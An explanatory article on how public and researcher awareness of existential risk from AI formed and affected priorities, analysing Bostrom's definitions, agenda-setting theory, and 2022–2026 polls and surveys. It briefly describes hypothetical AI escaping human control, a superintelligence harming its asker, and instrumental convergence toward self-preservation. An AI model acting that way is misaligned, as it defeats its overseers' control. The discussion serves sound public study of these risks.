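# Public awareness of existential risk from advanced AI and its effect on priorities

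## Existential risk, public attention and how priorities are set

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the early 2000s a small number of philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea, mostly with each other. By 2023 AI researchers were signing open letters about it and governments were holding a summit in Britain on the dangers of the most capable systems. People who take the risk seriously have generally assumed that wider awareness helps, since voters and officials who know of a danger are more likely to legislate against it or spend money on it, including on research. That assumption is reasonable but can fail, because people may worry about a danger and still rank it below many others, and governments may act for reasons that have little to do with public worry.

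### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure. Genocide is terminal for one people, while the thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity could recover from it. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

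In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept both halves of the definition and divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. It might reach maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair, or in a good form that is later ruined. Bostrom acknowledged that deciding whether a future is bad beyond repair requires a value judgement, and noted that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. Pollsters also tend to ask only about extinction, because "human extinction" is short enough to fit into a survey question.

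A thought experiment that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit helps explain why someone would rank existential risk above more likely disasters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all later human history. His conclusion depends on giving future lives weight comparable to present ones. Someone who rejects that premise can still fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, but has less reason to put a small chance of it ahead of everything else.

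Concern about existential risk from advanced AI centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In Bostrom's 2002 example, people ask such a system to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The worry is that a very powerful system could cause such harm without malice if its makers specified its goal badly. Sceptics doubt that a system so capable would pursue a goal so crudely, or that people would give it such power and be unable to take it back. They also object that nobody can reliably quantify the danger. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that much of the risk lay in "rather speculative scenarios" that rigorous statistics could not assess, but denied that this made it negligible. Other critics argue that attention to extinction takes attention or resources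 from harms AI already causes, an objection that has become known as the distraction argument.

Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that this method is useless for a disaster with no survivors. Public attention to existential risk therefore has to come before the disaster. He called for raising public awareness so that political debate about countermeasures could begin, and in 2013 he acknowledged that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might some day increase support for reducing existential risk.

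### Awareness, concern, salience and priority

A bus driver might agree to a long telephone poll a month before an election. When the interviewer asks for the most important problem facing the country, she says prices. When asked what might one day wipe out humanity, she thinks of nuclear war. The interviewer first mentions AI near the end, asking how worried she is that it could cause human extinction. She says she is very worried, and she means it, but in November she votes for the candidate she trusts to lower her grocery bill.

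Her last answer expresses concern, because she says she is worried when a question names the risk. It does not show awareness, which means connecting AI with human extinction at all. When the interviewer asked about the end of humanity, she named something else, so the later question may have introduced the idea to her. Awareness is therefore best measured by questions that do not mention AI. Salience is how prominent an issue is compared with others, whether in people's minds, in the news or in research. For her, prices are far more salient than AI. Priority is what a voter or an institution gives money, time, law or votes to when these are scarce, and she does not base her one vote on AI.

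The same distinctions apply to a government. A minister's speech about extinction raises the salience of the risk, but paying for a testing laboratory out of another programme's budget makes the risk a priority.

Poll results therefore depend heavily on whether a question is prompted, naming the risk, or unprompted, leaving respondents to name it themselves. The standard unprompted measure of salience in the United States is the "most important problem" question. The political scientist Mueller (1996) described it as "something of a contest", in which people have to pick one problem from all those in the day's news. Issues that people care about can rank very low. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reports that when pollsters gave Americans a list of fifteen national problems in January 1996, the environment came fourteenth. When CBS and the *New York Times* asked an open question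 in late May, it did not make the list. *Resources* describes the environment in those years as a "settled" issue, one that could return to prominence if people came to distrust their leaders' handling of it. On this reading, the public can have considerable dormant concern about an issue with low salience, and a poll that measures only one of the two will mislead about what voters might do later.

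### Three accounts of how attention becomes priority

Agenda-setting is the effect of attention, especially in the news, on which issues the public and governments treat as important. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), quote Bernard Cohen's observation that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The classic evidence is their study of the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that the town mostly relied on. The media's emphasis on the main issues, such as foreign policy and law and order, matched the voters' emphasis almost exactly,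 with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items.

McCombs and Shaw did not regard the correlation as proof. Their tables list only five main issues, and a very high correlation is easier to get with five points than with fifty. They also addressed two other explanations. Voters and journalists might both have been reacting to the same events, but McCombs and Shaw replied that few voters see national politics except through the media. Editors might instead have been covering what readers already cared about, but they thought this unlikely because other studies had found that journalists' and readers' tastes differed widely. Their reply about events is weaker for AI in general, since people who use a chatbot at work can form a view without a newspaper, but it is stronger for extinction, which nobody has experienced.

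*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how later research moved from studying how prominent an issue is to studying which of its attributes are emphasized. Coverage of share prices and jobs can keep AI on the front pages for a month while existential risk barely appears.

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first, a bad condition exists but alarms only a few experts. A dramatic event then alarms the public too, and people are confident that the problem can be solved. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that people who benefit from the present arrangement would bear part of that cost. Interest declines as they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place in public attention. In the last stage,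 the problem persists and occasionally regains attention, but institutions founded when interest was high usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created during the American "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

Downs relied on observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) added a count of 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years on either side, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects, but the pattern did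 not hold everywhere. Housing activity peaked in the 1940s, and the following decades averaged about 16 changes each, the same as the 1930s. Peters and Hogwood also caution that a reorganised bureau is an imperfect sign of a changed policy.

Whether the cycle fits existential risk from AI is uncertain. Downs thought it typical of problems that hurt a minority, are caused by arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and no longer excite people. AI partly fits this description because it brings large benefits to its makers and users. But extinction would harm everyone, and new systems keep renewing the excitement. Downs also believed that conditions are usually at their worst before the public notices. AI is still becoming more powerful, so the danger could instead be greater after the public has lost interest.

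The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, Kingdon pictured three streams: problems that people want solved, policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon's own example was urban mass transit. Its advocates put forward much the same proposal, federal support for city buses and trains, first as a cure for traffic jams, later as a cure for air pollution when the environmental movement was strong, and then as a way to save energy when fuel ran short in the 1970s.

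A remedy may need to exist before people notice a problem, contrary to the usual picture in which they notice it and then look for one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this is because attention often shifts to another subject before anyone can work out options from scratch; most policy windows close unused. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly thought out, technically workable and easy to implement. A plan that has sat unused for five years can become law in a month of public alarm, partly because the work of preparing it was already done.

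Some evidence suggests that public attention matters less than these accounts imply. The study behind Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* drew on 268 scholarly histories of American domestic policy since 1945. Significant new laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions on an issue were no more likely when the public considered it the country's most important problem. This seems to conflict with Peters and Hogwood's finding about timing. The difference is probably partly due to what each study counted, since opening or merging an office is a much easier response to public worry than passing a law that historians later judge significant. For the same reason, new institutes and advisory bodies on existential risk are weaker evidence of a changed priority than binding rules are.

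### The problem of cause

A new AI capability can cause both public concern and government action, which makes it hard to tell whether the concern influenced the action. Suppose a company releases a model with an alarming capability. Newspapers cover it for two weeks, polls show more worry, and the next month a government announces mandatory testing. Public alarm may have prompted the decision, or officials may have seen the capability for themselves, perhaps in private tests before the release, and would have acted without the news coverage. McCombs and Shaw faced the same difficulty in 1968, and it is worse for AI because new capabilities arrive every few months, so almost any policy closely follows some piece of news.

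People can also generate public attention to advance priorities they already hold. Kingdon called people who push ideas on to the agenda policy entrepreneurs, and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). A minister who wants a summit can give speeches about extinction, brief reporters, and then cite the coverage as evidence of public demand. A company leader who warns of catastrophe may sincerely believe it, or may favour rules that rivals would find hard to meet, or both, and the headlines will look the same. In 2013, Bostrom warned that speculative talk of risk could be used to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties.

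People retell warnings that preceded a law or a large grant, but soon forget waves of alarm that came to nothing. Anyone who studies only the famous episodes will therefore overestimate how much public attention affects priorities.

To tell these possibilities apart in a particular case, it helps to ask which kind of attention changed. An increase in news stories is different from an increase in prompted concern, and either can happen while unprompted awareness stays flat. Researchers' attention may also change without the public's.

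Any change in priorities after public attention rises should be measured in something scarce, such as money, staff, votes or legal force. What these are used for matters as much as how they are labelled. Bostrom expected that new money for existential risk might go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study. A grant programme can grow several times over without much of the money reaching the danger that inspired it.

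Public awareness of existential risk could have affected priorities in several ways. A donor may have read an open letter and given money, or a legislator may have feared losing a seat. Drafts, dates and the recollections of the people involved can support or rule out a particular explanation. For example, if a bill was written before a warning was published, the warning cannot have shaped its contents, though it may have helped the bill pass.

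A change in priorities could also be explained by the AI capability itself, commercial interest, rivalry between states, a change of government or plans already under way. Comparing countries can help separate these causes from public alarm. If two countries saw the same AI systems and passed similar laws, but the public took alarm in only one, the alarm probably had little effect.

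## What surveys and news coverage show about public awareness, 2022 to 2026

In August 2026, 34% of Americans in a small online survey named AI, unprompted, as something that could cause human extinction, up from 7% in December 2022. Concern is much higher in polls that name the danger, at up to 73% of adults, yet hardly anyone brings up AI when the subject is an election. These results are compatible because they measure awareness, concern and salience, respectively.

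### An open question about extinction

The 7% and the 34% come from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to make such risks better known. It asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI or something close to it counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not. The respondents are adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. The Observatory finds them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys for pay. If each survey had 300 respondents, the results and their sampling error look like this:

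| Survey | Named AI | Rough 95% range | Rise since previous survey | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% | 5 points in 4 months | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% | 3 points in 12 months | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% | 9 points in 20 months | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 29–39% | 10 points in 8 months | 2.7 |

The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). In a sample of 300, it is 2.5 percentage points for a share of 24% and 2.7 for a share of 34%. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, here 3.7 points, so a rise of ten points is about 2.7 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one pair of surveys in a hundred. The rise from 12% to 15%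 is only about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap of that size more than a quarter of the time. The rise from the first survey to the last is nearly nine standard errors.

The Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was growing faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The averages fit this pattern, rising 1.25 points a month in both the first and last intervals, compared with 0.45 a month between April 2024 and December 2025. But the difference between the two rates is only about 1.4 standard errors, so although the surveys are good evidence that awareness rose, they are weak evidence that the rise sped up.

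This arithmetic assumes that every American adult had the same chance of being in the sample, but Prolific's users chose to join. They spend time online and may well read more about AI than other Americans do, in which case the national figure is below 34%. A bigger sample would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate for Prolific's users. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded all opt-in polls from a comparison of surveys on AI and gave an extreme example of how they can mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

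A bias that stayed constant across surveys would distort the level but not the trend. Some biases may have grown, though. People who take online surveys for money may now paste an awkward open question into a chatbot, and a chatbot asked for three causes of extinction is quite likely to include AI. Almost nobody could have done that in early December 2022. This would raise the figure even if people's views had not changed. The Observatory calls its method rough, reports that some respondents do not take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

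Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 results raised two further objections. Someone may know the argument about AI and still think three other disasters more probable, and listing AI in the top three reveals little about how likely a person thinks extinction is. The Observatory accepted both points but doubted that they had much effect, because few people seriously fear three other causes of extinction. That reply is not wholly convincing, because the question asks for three answers even from people who don't have three fears. Someone who has read a great deal about AI could still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. Asking for three could also inflate the figure, if people who can think of only two causes add AI because they remember a film about robots.

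Mentions of AI rose even though the United States and Israel began military strikes on Iran in February 2026. The strikes might have been expected to put nuclear war on more lists and push AI off some of them.

### What happens when the question names the danger

The Observatory also asked people directly for the probability of extinction. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not seem to see AI as an existential risk. Polls that mention the danger may likewise record worries that the question prompted.

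Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The wording is easy to agree with, because a threat to survival need not end in extinction and "could potentially" covers even a remote chance. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair as long as "a risk" can be a very small one.

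Two weeks earlier, Public First had polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico*, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. A newspaper could accurately print 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it counted, and the headlines used 63%. Similarly, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who are "concerned" is 38% or 73%, depending on whether "somewhat" counts.

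The 34%, 37% and 38% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the surveys asked about different things, and they don't show that about a third of Americans are truly worried. In the Observatory's survey, 34% of respondents listed AI among three possible causes of extinction, and some of them may think all three very unlikely. In Public First's, 37% rated the size of a risk that the pollster had described to them. In Quinnipiac's, 38% expressed a strong feeling about a threat that might fall short of extinction.

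CBS News asked an even broader question. Its *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Someone could say yes to that because they expect a rogue program to empty bank accounts, not because they fear extinction.

Prompted questions can also hide whether people fear AI itself or the humans using it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have had in mind a terrorist or a hostile government with a powerful tool, rather than the system beyond human control that Bostrom described. Both could be existential risks, but they call for different remedies, because limiting who may use a dangerous model does little about a model that escapes its owner's control.

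In survey questions about AI in general, the answer options affect the share of optimists much more than the share of pessimists. Roser compared five surveys with random samples. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. The negative share was about the same in both surveys, but the positive share was nearly four times as high in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways, so the missing middle option cannot explain the whole gap.

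Support for restricting AI doesn't reliably indicate a belief that it could cause human extinction. In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. Fewer people, 37%, saw a significant or almost certain risk to humanity. The Observatory found that people who did not name AI as a cause of extinction often supported a government-mandated pause. People can want a pause because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, or because they dislike the companies. In December 2025 the Observatory thought that rules aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, were unlikely to win majority support.

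About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% of its respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Americans can apparently worry about the risk without trusting the people who warn of it, and some may worry more because the people who build these systems seem untrustworthy.

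### A widening gap between left and right

Prompted concern has risen since 2023 among American liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, but that cannot easily explain why concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell one point among conservatives.

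Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone do not explain the difference. Politics probably explains part of it. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, which gives his supporters a reason to discount those warnings and his opponents a reason to embrace them.

People also tend to see more problems in their country when the party they oppose governs it. Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, report that the share of Democrats who called inflation a very big problem rose from 53% in February 2025 to 74% in April 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 73% to 55%. If worry about AI follows the same pattern, some of the increase among liberals reflects general pessimism about the country. The same pattern should have made conservatives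 less worried after their party took power in 2025, but their level of worry stayed flat. A real increase in their concern about AI may have offset the reassurance of having a president from their own party.

The partisan gap varies with the question. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than twice the 10-point gap in the Public First poll. The YouGov figures count only people with strong concerns, and partisans seem to differ more in how strongly they feel than in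 whether they see any danger.

Worry has also grown in Britain, where Trump's views carry less weight with voters, so American party politics is probably not the whole explanation. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, in a week of public warnings about the technology. The "impact of AI" includes jobs and much else, though. On 10 September, YouGov (2026) had asked Britons in a daily question whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question doesn't measure the same thing as Quinnipiac's, since a person may consider a disaster realistic without worrying about it.

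### Concern without priority

In a July 2026 Pew experiment, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which one issue they would most like to hear local candidates for Congress talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Half the sample, 1,793 people, answered in their own words. The other 1,761 chose from a list of five issues, which did not include AI, or wrote in another.

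| Issue | Own words | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not offered |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

Health care gained far more from being listed than foreign policy did. People who would not have thought of health care in time recognised it on the list. Listing AI would presumably have raised its 2% as well. If its share had doubled, as immigration's did, it would have reached 4%. A fivefold rise, like education's, would have taken it to 10%, still far behind the economy.

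In the same survey, 49% said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 44% for people being unable to find work and 56% for petrol prices. But when Pew asked an open question about what candidates should discuss, one person in fifty named AI. A month later, a third of the Observatory's respondents named AI in answer to an open question. Neither question mentioned AI, but the Observatory's prompted people to think about human extinction, while Pew's prompted them to think about an election.

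The 2% is also an upper limit on the share who wanted to hear about existential risk, since the category covered all of technology. Some of those people presumably wanted to hear about jobs, children's use of chatbots or data centres being built nearby.

Many surveys use a fixed list of problems that leaves out AI, and their results are easy to misread. Gracia and Shepard's April 2026 survey for Pew covered 13 national problems, none of which was AI. The share of Americans who called a problem very big ranged from 74% for the role of money in politics to 36% each for unemployment and domestic terrorism. The survey did not measure how serious Americans think AI is, so it is not proof that they are indifferent to it. Respondents also rated each problem separately instead of choosing between them, so one person could call all 13 very big.

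By October, after the September warnings, the leading issues were still familiar ones. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives the same order and reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and 50% said the same of health care. That month, Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters considered the economy "very important" to their vote. The change from "extremely" to "very" probably accounts for most of the 34-point gap, so percentages from different lists are not comparable even when the issue is the same.

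Shortly before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The article also mentions a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. When AI does influence votes, the reason may be opposition to local data centres.

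Politicians' staff had reached a similar view of voters months before. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the midterms. In April 2026, 93% of them included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Staff may have underestimated public concern about AI. Even so, a legislator whose adviser says voters do not care about AI has little electoral reason to spend time on it.

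Voters who do care may also have trouble expressing it when they vote, because it is hard to punish one party for its position on AI if the other party's seems no better. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33% on the budget deficit and 21% on immigration.

Open-ended questions about the whole country produce the same ranking as questions about elections. In Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, 29% of respondents in February 2026 named some aspect of government or political leadership as the most important problem and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation.

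Gallup has also asked people in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most pressing problem, and the leading answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might well answer "jobs" without mentioning AI, but a fear of extinction would not fit as obviously under any of the leading answers. The survey did not measure whether people had heard of existential risk from AI, and it ended before the events of 2026.

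### News coverage as an explanation

The Observatory attributed the 2026 rise in awareness to faster progress in AI, a "rogue AI summer" of incidents, and heavy media attention, but offered this only as a personal impression. The three are hard to separate, since journalists report on new capabilities and incidents.

The total number of stories about AI would be a poor test of the media's effect on public awareness of extinction risk, because it can grow without any increase in coverage of extinction. A content analysis, in which researchers sort a sample of stories by subject, would need to count stories about extinction separately from those about jobs, bias, misuse, share prices and data centres. It would also need to cover the months between surveys, to see whether awareness rose after coverage of extinction or only alongside coverage of AI in general.

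The timing of the Observatory's surveys allows a rough test of whether major news events had a lasting effect on awareness. Two of the most widely reported events on the subject took place between the surveys of April 2023 and April 2024: the statement on extinction that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023, and the British summit that November. Over that period the share naming AI went from 12% to 15%. Allowing for sampling error, the true change could have been anything from a fall of two points to a rise of eight, so the events may have had some lasting effect, but not a large one. Awareness may have jumped in the summer of 2023 and then faded, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict, or the warnings may mainly have reached people who had already heard them.

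The later increase is harder to date. Awareness rose by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, but no survey took place in those 20 months, so almost any event in that period could have caused the rise. The series also lacks a baseline from before ChatGPT, because the first survey took place within weeks of its launch.

News coverage also influences when polls are conducted. Public First, CBS, YouGov and Quinnipiac all published polls with questions about AI's dangers within three weeks in September 2026, when the warnings were on the front pages. Respondents had just been reading about the subject, and the results then became news. Polls commissioned in quieter months might well have found less concern. A comparison of such polls from 2023 and 2026 therefore covers periods of alarm and omits the calmer periods between them.

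Answers to a question that Quinnipiac repeated suggest that a burst of coverage can leave general opinion unchanged. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the summer's incidents and the warnings that followed, 53% did. Opinion has worsened over a longer period. In Pew's surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered the more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But by the spring of 2026 most Americans already had a low opinion of AI, so fewer people were left who could turn against it. The Observatory's figure still rose by ten points between December and August, so the news may have changed what people fear from AI more than how many of them dislike it.

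## How much attention AI researchers and academic journals give to existential risk

AI researchers can appear calm or alarmed about existential risk, depending on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a University College London team asked thousands of them in 2024 what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. Eight months before that survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) had asked a similar group for probabilities, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same researchers could give both answers. Existential risk appears to get even less attention in academic publishing, where only a small fraction of AI papers concern safety and most of those never mention extinction.

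### The survey behind the 3% figure

The UCL team wanted to know whether the prominent voices in public debate represented the field's views. No list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed an English-only survey to 99,516 of them, picked at random, and kept it open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Some respondents were social scientists who study AI, or scientists from other fields who use it, but three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. Seventy-seven per cent worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

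O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. The team kept only the completed surveys with a ticked consent box, which left 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the rival survey by the research group that ran it, accordingly puts UCL's rate at 4% and its own at 15%. A low rate leaves a lot of room for error if the people who ignored the email had different worries from those who answered. The direction of any such error is hard to guess, because a researcher who thinks about extinction every day might have been keen to answer, or might have deleted a message from a department that studies science and society.

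In a survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the answers into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126. The sampling error is only about ±0.6 points, so the true figure is low among the kind of people who answer such surveys.

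Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer as the main coder of these answers and stresses that existential risk did not reach the top ten. It came sixteenth. But when a coder divides answers into 51 categories, none can be very large, and a worry's rank depends on where the coder draws the lines. Four other categories lie close to existential risk:

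| Category | Share of answers | People (approx.) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | 59 | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
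| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Together, the categories related to AI escaping control make up 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into two of these categories and some answers have little to do with extinction. For example, one person in the alignment category was worried about important decisions that people already hand to AI. A fair comparison also merges the categories about how people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and the total was nearly 25%. Even using the full 12%, researchers worried about what people do with AI roughly twice as often as they worried about AI escaping control.

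The categories do not match Bostrom's definition of existential risk either. "Catastrophic" harm may be much less severe than existential harm, while someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone would probably have been counted under malicious use. Some respondents rejected the idea of existential risk from AI outright, including one who wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence, only how people use far more "stupid" AI. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

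O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's phrase for the view that AI resembles earlier technologies and that societies can manage it in similar ways. The researchers' worries fit that view, but their expectations do not. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

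The researchers' answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out when the results first appeared. The answers were almost two years old when *Nature* discussed the survey in April 2026, in an article headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder".

### Surveys that ask for a probability

In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid respondents, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The survey asked the 2,778 people who took part how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used three versions of the question, each given to a random group of roughly a third of the sample.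 The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. It was also at least 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" more than a year after UCL closed its own survey. AI Impacts' 2023 figures are therefore even older than UCL's.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. O'Donovan and colleagues add that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. They also note that the group behind the survey has a particular interest in existential risk. One could say something similar about the UCL team, which presents its result as a "corrective"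 to the field of AI safety.

AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. Among respondents who had thought about the social effects of very advanced AI only a little or hardly at all, the median was also 5%. This is a weaker answer to the complaint about wording, because people who have barely considered a subject are the most likely to be influenced by how a question is phrased. They may naturally write "5%" to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and those who would have been just as happy with 0.1% pull the median up. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, does not treat the numbers as reliable forecasts. She argues that they are worth collecting because many people used to assume that nobody who works on AI was worried, and the answers show that this is false.

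In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

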